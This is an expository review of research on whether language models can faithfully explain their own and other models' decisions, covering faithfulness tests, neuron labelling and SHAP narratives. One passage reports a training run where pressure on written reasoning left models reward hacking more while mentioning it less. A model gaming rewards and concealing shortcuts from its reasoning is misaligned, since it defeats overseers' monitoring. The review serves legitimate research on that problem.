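In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score each word from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with those from LIME and occlusion, done here by deleting one word at a time. ChatGPT gave the scores before the label in one version of the prompt and after it in the other.

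To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scored words and measured how much ChatGPT's stated confidence fell. If the scores are accurate, the fall should be large. They also tried keeping only those words, which should cause only a small fall.

| Order | Source of the scores | Fall without the top words | Fall with only the top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
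| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Scores first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Label first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's and took much less computation, because LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation. But the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may not distinguish good scores from bad ones, or that all three methods are mediocre and a better explanation exists.

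Good evidence supports the first possibility. In another test, the researchers compared each word's score with the effect of deleting it. Occlusion's scores are those effects, so it should have done very well, but the correlation was about zero for every method. Deleting one word often left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged, so many of the effects were tied. ChatGPT's word scores had many ties too. The average sentence had 18.2 words but only 2.7 different scores when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and 5.7 when it gave the label first. The researchers broke ties at random, so chance partly determined which words they removed.

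Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the labels. One review calls it "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. Its scores for the whole sentence add up to +2.3, but it labelled the review negative. If the empty text counted as neutral, Shapley values for a negative prediction would add up to a negative number. In another review, "conflicted" scored −0.5 when ChatGPT gave the scores first and 0.8 when it gave the label first.

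Requesting the scores also lowered ChatGPT's accuracy, from 92% without an explanation to 88% when the scores followed the label and 85% when they came first. A model asked to explain its answer therefore behaves differently from one asked only for a label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because of this problem. It also argues that a model has no access to information about how it made a prediction, because it generates the explanation through the same process as the prediction.

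### Do the tests measure faithfulness or consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank go further and argue that the existing tests don't measure faithfulness at all. The tests change a model's input and check whether its outputs remain consistent. But one part of the network could produce the answer while another produces a matching explanation. They therefore regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so passing a test does not establish that an explanation is faithful.

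Several of the tests gave widely different results on the same 11 open models and five tasks, which is further reason to doubt that the tests all measure one quality. Chat models were more consistent than the base models they came from, but consistency had no clear relationship with model size.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to score how much each input token contributes to the answer and to each token of the explanation, then measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. If the applicant's income accounted for 60% of the contributions to a loan refusal but only 5% of the contributions to the explanation, CC-SHAP would count this difference as inconsistent. The method needs no specially written cues, and nobody has to judge whether the explanation mentions them.

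CC-SHAP can still miss an important kind of unfaithfulness, in which the explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer. If an applicant's religion influenced both the refusal and the wording of an explanation that discusses only debt, the two sets of scores might still agree closely. The estimates may also be noisy, because the method uses only 41 altered inputs for a 20-token prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* needed far more for stable Shapley values, though it studied classifiers. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a measure of consistency and say that measuring faithfulness remains unsolved.

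Their objection is strongest for reasons given after the answer. A chain of thought is part of the input from which the model generates its answer, so changing it tests a possible cause of the answer. When adding a mistake to the reasoning changes the answer, the model must have used the text, but the experiment does not show how. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out.

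### Self-explanations as predictions

Many people who ask for an explanation mainly want to know what the model would do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much a self-explanation helps with this. In one task, a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model receives the patient's details and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model would answer for a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patients come from real data and differ in at most two features. The score is

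NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the second model's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the score is 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The benefit was largest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

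This is the best evidence here that self-explanations can be useful without being complete, but some were badly misleading. For Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, 15.1% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, compared with between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models listed. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to that principle.

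The study also claims that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
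| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family. The differences were statistically reliable but small, since the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the gain could therefore come from knowledge that many capable models share, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease.

The explanations also omit a lot. Qwen3-32B's answers vary between runs, which limits how well anyone can predict them, but always predicting its most likely answer would still have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. A model can evidently name some of the relevant features without being able to predict exactly when its answer would change, which is consistent with the poor results for self-generated counterfactuals.

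The main experiments cover only two-way decisions about cases described by a few features. The score is also an average, so it is weak evidence about any one explanation.

### Training models to report on themselves

Rewarding faithful self-explanations might help if poor ones partly reflect the weak training incentives that Mayne and colleagues described. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward based on the hidden-cue test. During training, the model answers a question with and without an inserted cue. It should mention the cue if the cue changed its decision and omit it otherwise. If every mention were rewarded, the model could learn to list every possible influence. Training on inserted cues might still do little to improve how the model reports influences that nobody thought to insert.

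Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of other explanation methods. The models learned to describe what activates an internal feature, to predict the effect of activation patching, and to predict whether deleting part of a prompt, such as "Hint: B", would change the answer. In the main experiment, the trained models described features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of results below shows how well their descriptions matched existing labels for sparse autoencoder features. The second shows how well descriptions of complete activation vectors predicted when similar activations would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

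| Source of the descriptions | Match with existing labels | Prediction of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training helped a great deal with the labels and less with complete activations. Llama-3.1-8B described itself better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B described it, and Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same series, described Llama-3.1-8B just as well. Similar internal representations seem to matter more than being the same model, and Li and colleagues found that explanations improved with this similarity.

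In this experiment, a trained copy describes the original, unchanged model, so this is not self-explanation in the strict sense. The copy was trained on data from other methods, so it may learn their mistakes. For example, if an existing label misses half of the texts that activate a feature, a copy that reproduces the label perfectly will miss the same texts.

Other kinds of training can make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google examined how this affected reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

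During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the direct pressure caused the decline.

At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful for finding them. But someone who tracked only how often the reasoning mentioned hacking would have thought shortcuts were becoming rarer, when they were becoming more common.

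## Can a language model explain another model?

In the tests of self-explanations, another model's explanations were almost as useful as a model's own. This suggests that a language model can explain a decision it didn't make, but it needs some evidence of how the other model behaves.

### Inferring a rule from examples

Kroeger and colleagues relied on in-context learning, an LLM's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. For each prompt, they generated 10,000 altered cases and kept the 16 on which the other model was most confident. In the basic prompt, they asked the LLM to think about these examples and rank the features. In a guided version, they told it to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and insert it into a running ranking. The third prompt instead contained worked rankings from a method such as LIME.

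The models to be explained included logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, and two neural networks. They predicted whether blood donors would return, whether defendants would commit a violent crime if released, whether credit card holders would default, and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

For logistic regression, Kroeger and colleagues compared each ranking with the model's coefficients. Rank agreement is the share of top features that appear in the right position. If the correct order is income, debt, age and the LLM answers income, age, debt, its rank agreement for the top three is 1/3, although it named the right features. These are the averages over the top one, two and three features, for 100 cases per dataset:

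| Source of the ranking | Blood donors | Defendants | Credit cards | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, guided prompt | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 clearly learned something from the examples, but its lead over SHAP is not very informative. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is roughly its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average. Someone with an average income therefore gets a SHAP score near zero for income, even if income has the largest coefficient. The coefficients and GPT-4's examples both show which features the prediction is most sensitive to, whereas SHAP measures how much each value contributed to the prediction.

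Neural networks have no single set of coefficients, so Kroeger and colleagues added small random changes to the top-ranked features and measured the average change in the predicted probability:

PGI = E|f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the network, x is the original case and x′ is the altered one. PGI stands for prediction gap on important features. On the defendants, the smaller network's PGI was 0.146 with GPT-4's guided ranking, 0.149 with gradients and 0.092 with a random ranking. On the blood donors, the three figures were 0.104, 0.115 and 0.090. GPT-4 therefore came close to gradients on one dataset and was only a little better than chance on the other.

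Some of the failures had little to do with the models being explained. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 identified the most important feature for logistic regression in every credit card case but in only 1% of the defendants' cases, below the 13% for random guesses. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 listing features alphabetically when their importance was similar. Its rankings also got worse with more than 16 examples, while LIME improved with more examples.

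On text, Kroeger and colleagues deleted the three words ranked most important to a small sentiment classifier's prediction and measured how much its probability changed. On Amazon reviews, GPT-4 with the basic prompt nearly matched LIME. The probability changed by 0.41 for GPT-4's words, 0.43 for LIME's and 0.30 for random words. On film reviews, the change for GPT-4's words was 0.33, much closer to the 0.29 for random words than to the 0.49 for LIME's.

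The prompt with worked rankings scored highest, often close to the method GPT-4 was imitating. For logistic regression, however, the task can be very easy. The coefficients never change, so gradients rank the features in the same order for every case, and GPT-4 could get a near-perfect score by repeating the ranking in the examples.

### The model's rule or general knowledge?

Kroeger and colleagues labelled the features in their tables with letters, such as A to F. Because the letters did not reveal that A was income or B was age, GPT-4's above-chance results on those tables must have come from the examples. But this does not show that an LLM would still use the examples if the prompt included the real names. It might rank "credit score" first because of associations learned in training.

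An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by changing only the names while keeping the credit model and examples fixed. One prompt would use the real names, another letters, and a third would swap the labels "income" and "debt". If the LLM still ranked "income" first when that column contained the debts, it would be relying on general knowledge. Neither Kroeger and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues ran this comparison. Geng and colleagues suggest related tests for future work, such as adding decoy features or shuffling a supplied ranking.

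Their own test used real feature names. In the version without worked examples, the prompt contained one borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, but no other outputs of the credit model. This left the LLM with little except general knowledge. In another version, the prompt also contained two borrowers from the training data with their correct top four features. One had the highest predicted risk. The other had the lowest, with an income of $6 million and a loan of $5,000. The table shows the average share of the correct top four features that each LLM named:

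| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Four random features | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Claude's 6.4% is lower than an LLM would have scored by picking features at random, so Claude must have consistently preferred features that this model hardly used. Geng and colleagues also suspect that the LLMs relied on general ideas about credit risk.

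The improvement with two examples does not show that the LLMs worked out the credit model's rule. The examples for logistic regression named seven different features as important, and an LLM could have reused some of them for the next borrower. Reusing features would work better for logistic regression than for XGBoost, whose important features vary more between borrowers.

The scoring may also be too strict. The data list a borrower's lowest and highest FICO score (a common US credit score) as separate features, but the two differ by only four points in every printed example, so they carry almost the same information. An LLM that named one when the reference ranking contained the other would still be marked wrong.

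General knowledge can be correct about lending and still wrong about a particular credit model. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, demonstrates this with simulated credit scores:

Score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Li trained several models on these scores, all with low error, and compared their average Shapley values. Under the true formula, utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 against 24), but in one of the neural networks the order was reversed (22.6 against 25.4). An explanation based on the true formula would therefore misdescribe that network.

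Li's own method has LLMs write explanations and revise them until they improve predictions. Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data. But an applicant who wants to know why a lender's model refused a loan needs an explanation faithful to that model.

### Reasons that appeal to a user

An explanation of a recommendation can be useful without describing what the recommender system computed. Many streaming services use collaborative filtering, which recommends films liked by people with similar ratings. An LLM explaining such a recommendation might tell a user that the film will suit someone who enjoys slow, tense thrillers. This may be true of both the film and the user, but the system may have no information about pace or tension. The LLM has given a justification, which is a reason to accept the recommendation. An account of the computation would instead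 identify the ratings that led to the recommendation.

*On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* selected six studies from 232 papers, and most of the evidence in them is about how users react to explanations. In one study, 97 people preferred explanations from LLMs such as Llama 2 to ones from older methods, and liked their detail, creativity and background information. Another study proposed ten criteria for judging explanations, including persuasiveness and trust. A system could do well on all of these even if its explanations had nothing to do with how it ranked the items it recommended.

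In the clearest example, a study of ChatGPT with 94 participants, reasons based on a user's preferences were more persuasive than generic ones only when the recommended films were picked at random from popular titles. The user's preferences played no part in choosing those films, so those preferences could not have been the real reason for the recommendation.

The review describes this as a shift from technical transparency to perceived transparency, and suggests combining LLMs with formal explanation methods. Someone choosing a film mainly wants to know whether they will enjoy it, so a good justification may be enough. A rejected loan applicant has more reason to care what the model computed, because a plausible but wrong explanation could lead them to pay off a debt that did not affect the model's output.

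### Grading explanations against exact answers

SHAP is an imperfect answer key for a credit model, but some artificial environments allow researchers to calculate the right answer exactly. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used this to test LLMs that explain an agent's actions. A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach and calculates, for example, the highest possible probability of reaching a goal. The calculation uses two linked quantities:

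Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′) and V(s) = max Q(s, a)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. V(s) is the chance of eventually reaching the goal from s with the best possible choices, and Q(s, a) is that chance if the agent first takes action a. V is 1 at the goal.

Suppose an agent on ice tries to move right. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each. If V is 0.9 for the square on the right, 0.5 for the square above and 0 for the hole below, then Q for moving right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. If every other action has a lower Q, an LLM that calls moving right the best action is correct, and this can be checked without a human judge.

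Gross and Spieker asked up to ten kinds of question in seven environments, such as which action is worst, which of two states is safer and whether any state in a group is a dead end. For each kind, they selected up to 20 cases that should be difficult. The scores are the average share of correct answers:

| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
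| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Water jugs | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Delivery | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Stock trading | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Job scheduling | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dam control | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Qwen3.5, the only one of the three run as a reasoning model, did best overall but was barely better than chance on job scheduling. Its two highest scores were on classic puzzles that probably appeared many times in its training data. It may have remembered the solutions, though the puzzles may also be easier because they involve no randomness. Changing the rules of the river-crossing puzzle so that the wolf ate cabbages would help show which explanation is right.

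The averages are less precise than they look because they give every kind of question equal weight, even though some kinds seem to have had only one test case. In the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, for example, every model scored exactly 0 or 1 when asked which of two states was safer.

The answers are provably correct about the environment, but none of the questions concerned the choices of a particular agent. If an agent walks towards a hole because of a flaw in its training, an LLM can correctly call this the worst action without identifying the flaw that caused it. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations.

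A language model can struggle to explain an actual decision even with complete information. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two LLMs on behaviour trees, which are branching sets of rules that robots use to select actions. The prompt contained everything needed to find the cause of a decision, yet both LLMs rarely identified the intended cause. The paper attributes this to difficulty linking causes to later effects.

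Another problem is that an LLM can restate a decision as if it were a reason. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains an LLM to explain an agent's decisions. The prompt includes only the situation, not the decision, so the LLM cannot simply repeat what the agent did.

### Labelling neurons

LLMs can also describe the parts of a network. Here too the LLM works from examples, but they are texts and a neuron's responses to them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons that they studied in GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises the three steps:

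1. **Propose.** GPT-4 reads texts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label such as "days of the week".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
3. **Score.** Software calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "On", "Wednesday", "in" and "Philadelphia" are 0, 8, 0 and 4. GPT-4 might predict 0, 8, 0 and 0 from the label "days of the week". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.87, even though the label doesn't cover one of the two words that activate the neuron.

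OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Most labels scored far lower. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the average score for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147. When the researchers searched that layer for combinations of neurons that would score well, the average rose to 0.718. This supports the view that single neurons are often the wrong unit to describe, although a search for high scores is likely to find some.

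More capable models wrote better labels, but GPT-4's were still worse than people's. Scores also fell sharply for labels of larger networks, which was discouraging because the method was meant to help people understand the largest models.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, published a different way to test labels in the same month. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on anything that turns a text into a number, including a neuron or a model of how part of the brain responds to language. It runs short phrases through the module, and GPT-3 proposes five labels based on a sample of the phrases with the strongest responses. For each label, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that do not. The score is

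(average response to fitting sentences − average response to other sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to ordinary text. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict a neuron's responses to existing texts, whereas SASC writes new texts and measures the real responses. It can therefore detect a label that is too broad, because some of the fitting sentences will fail to activate the module.

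Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules that respond to known topics, such as sports. SASC identified 88% of the topics, compared with 75% when they left out the scoring step. Its success rate fell to 67% when the phrases came from an unrelated collection of texts. Real neurons are probably harder to explain, because each artificial module was designed around one topic that a short phrase could describe.

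In a comparison with people's labels for 31 components of BERT, SASC's label had the higher score 61% of the time. But SASC chooses the label that maximises this score, which gives it an advantage over people who were not trying to maximise it.

### What a high score can miss

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8, of which they counted about 1,700. On average, 64% of the words that fit a label activated its neuron (a precision of 0.64), and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fit its label (a recall of 0.50). For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday".

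The original score can easily miss such errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The texts with the highest activations will all contain "2000", so only a random text could reveal the mistake. If a share n of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

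1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If n is 0.1%, that chance is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not tend to do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

Even an accurate label for what activates a neuron would not show what the neuron does. OpenAI had acknowledged that a neuron responding to full stops might prepare for a capital letter or count sentences. Huang and colleagues tested for an effect using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no effect across their tests of this kind.

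This is strong evidence against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit. The neurons could still contribute, because if the network spreads the information over many neurons, changing one may have no visible effect. Similarly, in GPT-2's name circuit, backup heads hid the effect of disabling the main ones.

### Millions of features

Later work moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which should be easier to name. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) provides free software that labels features automatically, because people cannot label millions by hand. In an example from the EleutherAI blog, the prompt marks the words that activate a feature, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the LLM has to recognise them as idioms. The LLM may also have to list the tokens that the feature makes more likely,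 which gives some evidence of the feature's effect. The ICML 2025 version of the paper adds five new ways to score the labels.

In 2026, researchers are also applying language models to units larger and smaller than these features. Natural language autoencoders describe a complete activation vector instead of naming its features one by one. Goodfire found that ordinary neurons are easier to describe than researchers had thought, which could make neuron labels useful again. If so, the low scores of 2023 may be partly due to the labelling methods and the choice of network. The new labels will still need the same checks for words they miss and for effects on the output.

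## What happens when a language model puts another method's output into words?

Turning a table of SHAP scores into a short prose account, called a narrative, is easier for an LLM than labeling a neuron or inferring a credit model's rule from examples. Recent models make few mistakes when the table is short, and software can find many of them. Readers tend to like narratives, but the evidence that narratives help them make better decisions is much weaker.

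### From scores to a checked narrative

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a 2026 paper by Yifan He and David Martens, gives an example in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicts whether a student will pass an exam. The prompt explains SHAP, describes the data and includes a table of SHAP scores. Each row has a feature's name, its score, its value for this student, its average value and a short description. The rows run from the largest absolute score to the smallest. The LLM must state the prediction, explain the four most important features in at most ten sentences, and end with a summary.

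The narrative in the example contains all three kinds of error that the system checks for:

- **Rank.** It swaps the importance of past failures and of how often the student goes out.
- **Sign.** It describes weekend alcohol consumption as a positive influence, although the SHAP score is negative.
- **Value.** It gives 5 for how often the student goes out, but the value in the table is 4.

To find these errors, the system gives the narrative to an LLM without the SHAP scores and asks for the rank, sign and value of each feature mentioned. Ordinary code then compares the answers with the table. For each kind of claim,

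accuracy = correct entries / (M × n)

where M is the number of narratives and n is the number of features in each. The student's narrative has a rank accuracy of 2/4, because swapping two features counts as two errors. Its sign and value accuracies are both 3/4. If a narrative mentions "many absences" without a number, the missing value counts as correct. The system reports the errors to the LLM that wrote the narrative, which then revises it.

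Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed this kind of check in *How good is my story?* and tested how well GPT-4o extracts the claims. They shuffled the SHAP scores in 60 tables before an LLM wrote the narratives, and the check found a rank or sign error in all 60. It wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives written by people. The shuffled scores were an easier test than a single reversed sign would be, because shuffling a table usually creates several errors and the check needed to find only one.

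People make these mistakes too. Of the 60 narratives that members of the research team wrote, seven contained errors or were too ambiguous to check.

### From answering questions to writing stories

TalkToModel, a dialogue system that Slack and colleagues published in 2023, puts explanations into words in response to users' questions. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, describe how it interprets a question, selects a suitable explanation method and turns the result into text. The replies are short, such as the most important features or a counterfactual. This format lets people follow up on whatever interests them, but it assumes that they know what to ask, as Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*

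Martens and colleagues wanted to give users a fuller account without requiring them to ask questions. Their system, XAIstories, gives GPT-4 a model's input and prediction together with the output of an explanation method, which GPT-4 puts into words. SHAPstories use SHAP scores, and CFstories use counterfactuals. For comparison, the researchers also generated "LLMstories", for which GPT-4 had to explain the prediction itself, without an explanation method's output.

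In one example, an image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed the label. Without this information, GPT-4 suggested that the lighthouse's long shape looked like a missile. With it, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch. The second explanation at least concerns a part of the image that affected the label. But the blurring showed only that the cloud mattered, so in putting that result into words, GPT-4 added its own guess about why.

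Martens and colleagues asked 82 people to write their own explanations for six misclassified images and compare them with GPT-4's. Participants found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when it was based on a counterfactual (a "CFstory"), and in 66.8% when GPT-4 had no evidence about how the classifier behaved (an "LLMstory"). The stories written without evidence were therefore almost as convincing as those based on a counterfactual.

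In a 2025 review that He and Martens draw on, Silvestri and colleagues judge narratives by their faithfulness to the underlying explanation method, their language and their usefulness to people. Faithfulness in this sense applies only when an LLM puts another method's output into words, because an LLM that explains a prediction on its own has no such output to match.

Explingo added automatic grading and let users choose the style. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, ask the user to write a few sample narratives, which one LLM imitates. Another LLM grades the new narratives for accuracy, completeness and similarity to the samples' style (fluency), and a formula grades their length. If a narrative scores too low, the software can show the ordinary SHAP graph instead. The table gives the average grades, each out of 4:

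| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One written by a person | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by a person, three generated and graded beforehand | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

The samples made the narratives shorter and closer to the desired style, but lowered their accuracy grades. The grader may be responsible for some of that loss. On one set of narratives about malicious PDF files, the accuracy grade was zero even in the best settings. Zytek and colleagues suspect that phrases like "the larger file size" caused this, because the grader had no information about typical file sizes.

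The grader matched the human accuracy labels on 96% of 50 test cases. The researchers had adjusted its prompt until it did well on those same cases, so the figure probably overstates the grader's reliability on new narratives.

### Revising until the check passes

He and Martens used their checks to guide revisions as well as grade the results. They started with 100 narratives about predictions from five datasets on topics including exam results, credit and diabetes. An older DeepSeek model had written four sets of these narratives, and they chose the worst to leave more room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both checker and writer, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two, a 90% reduction that the paper reports as its best result.

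Of the original narratives, 30% contained at least one error, even though average accuracy was 0.905 for rank, 0.958 for sign and 0.990 for value. The 30% figure matters more than these averages to an applicant or student, who receives only one narrative.

The researchers also varied the feedback. The simplest version named the errors. Another added the corrections, and a third also included advice from an LLM on how to make the text flow better. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had errors after two revisions:

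| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| Errors and corrections | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Errors, corrections and advice on style | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the right correction in the original prompt, but the other models did better when the feedback supplied it. The advice on style undid much of the improvement for every model. For example, the LLM that gave the advice suggested grouping all of a credit applicant's favourable factors, which could put the features in the wrong order of importance.

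The same kind of check produced these counts and guided the revisions, so the counts are not an independent measure of accuracy. Some of the reported errors were false alarms. If a narrative described one factor's effect as "slight" and another's as "minor", the LLM extracting the claims could misjudge which was more important. In one case Claude avoided this by adding phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which clarified a narrative that was arguably already correct.

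Claude's count fell from three to one when five models extracted the claims and voted on the result. Allowing nine revisions instead of two made little difference for most models. Longer narratives were harder to get right. With eight features instead of four, the original narratives had a rank accuracy of only about 0.75 according to Claude. Revision raised it to 0.94 with Claude but only to 0.83 with GPT-5.

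### Scores that contradict common sense

An LLM may change a SHAP score's meaning when the score seems implausible. In one of He and Martens' examples, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the LLM described it as a disadvantage.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this tendency by reversing the sign of every score in the tables, along with the features' order of importance. If the models had faithfully reported the reversed signs, about 4% should have ended up in the original direction, judging by the models' ordinary error rates. Instead, between 15% and 31% did, depending on the model. In the student data, the LLMs most often changed the sign for past failures, perhaps because it is hard to explain why failing more classes would help someone pass.

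This is a serious problem because implausible scores can be the most useful part of an explanation. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's flaw by giving a high score to the irrelevant word "Posting". A language model that replaces such scores with sensible reasons could hide the flaw. The sign check can catch these changes, and He and Martens found that revision fixed most of these cases in their original narratives.

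### What a match with SHAP leaves open

A narrative can match the SHAP table exactly and still mislead readers about the model. For "not bad", a correct narrative would say that "bad" counted slightly against the positive label. A reader might conclude that deleting "bad" would make the text more positive, but deleting it would change the label to negative.

The LLM can also add claims that do not appear in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked the LLM to suggest briefly why each feature mattered. For a model that predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match, an LLM might explain that fouls lower the chances because people dislike aggressive play. SHAP can show how fouls affect the prediction, but not why. Five of the 36 data scientists Martens and colleagues surveyed objected to this in SHAPstories.

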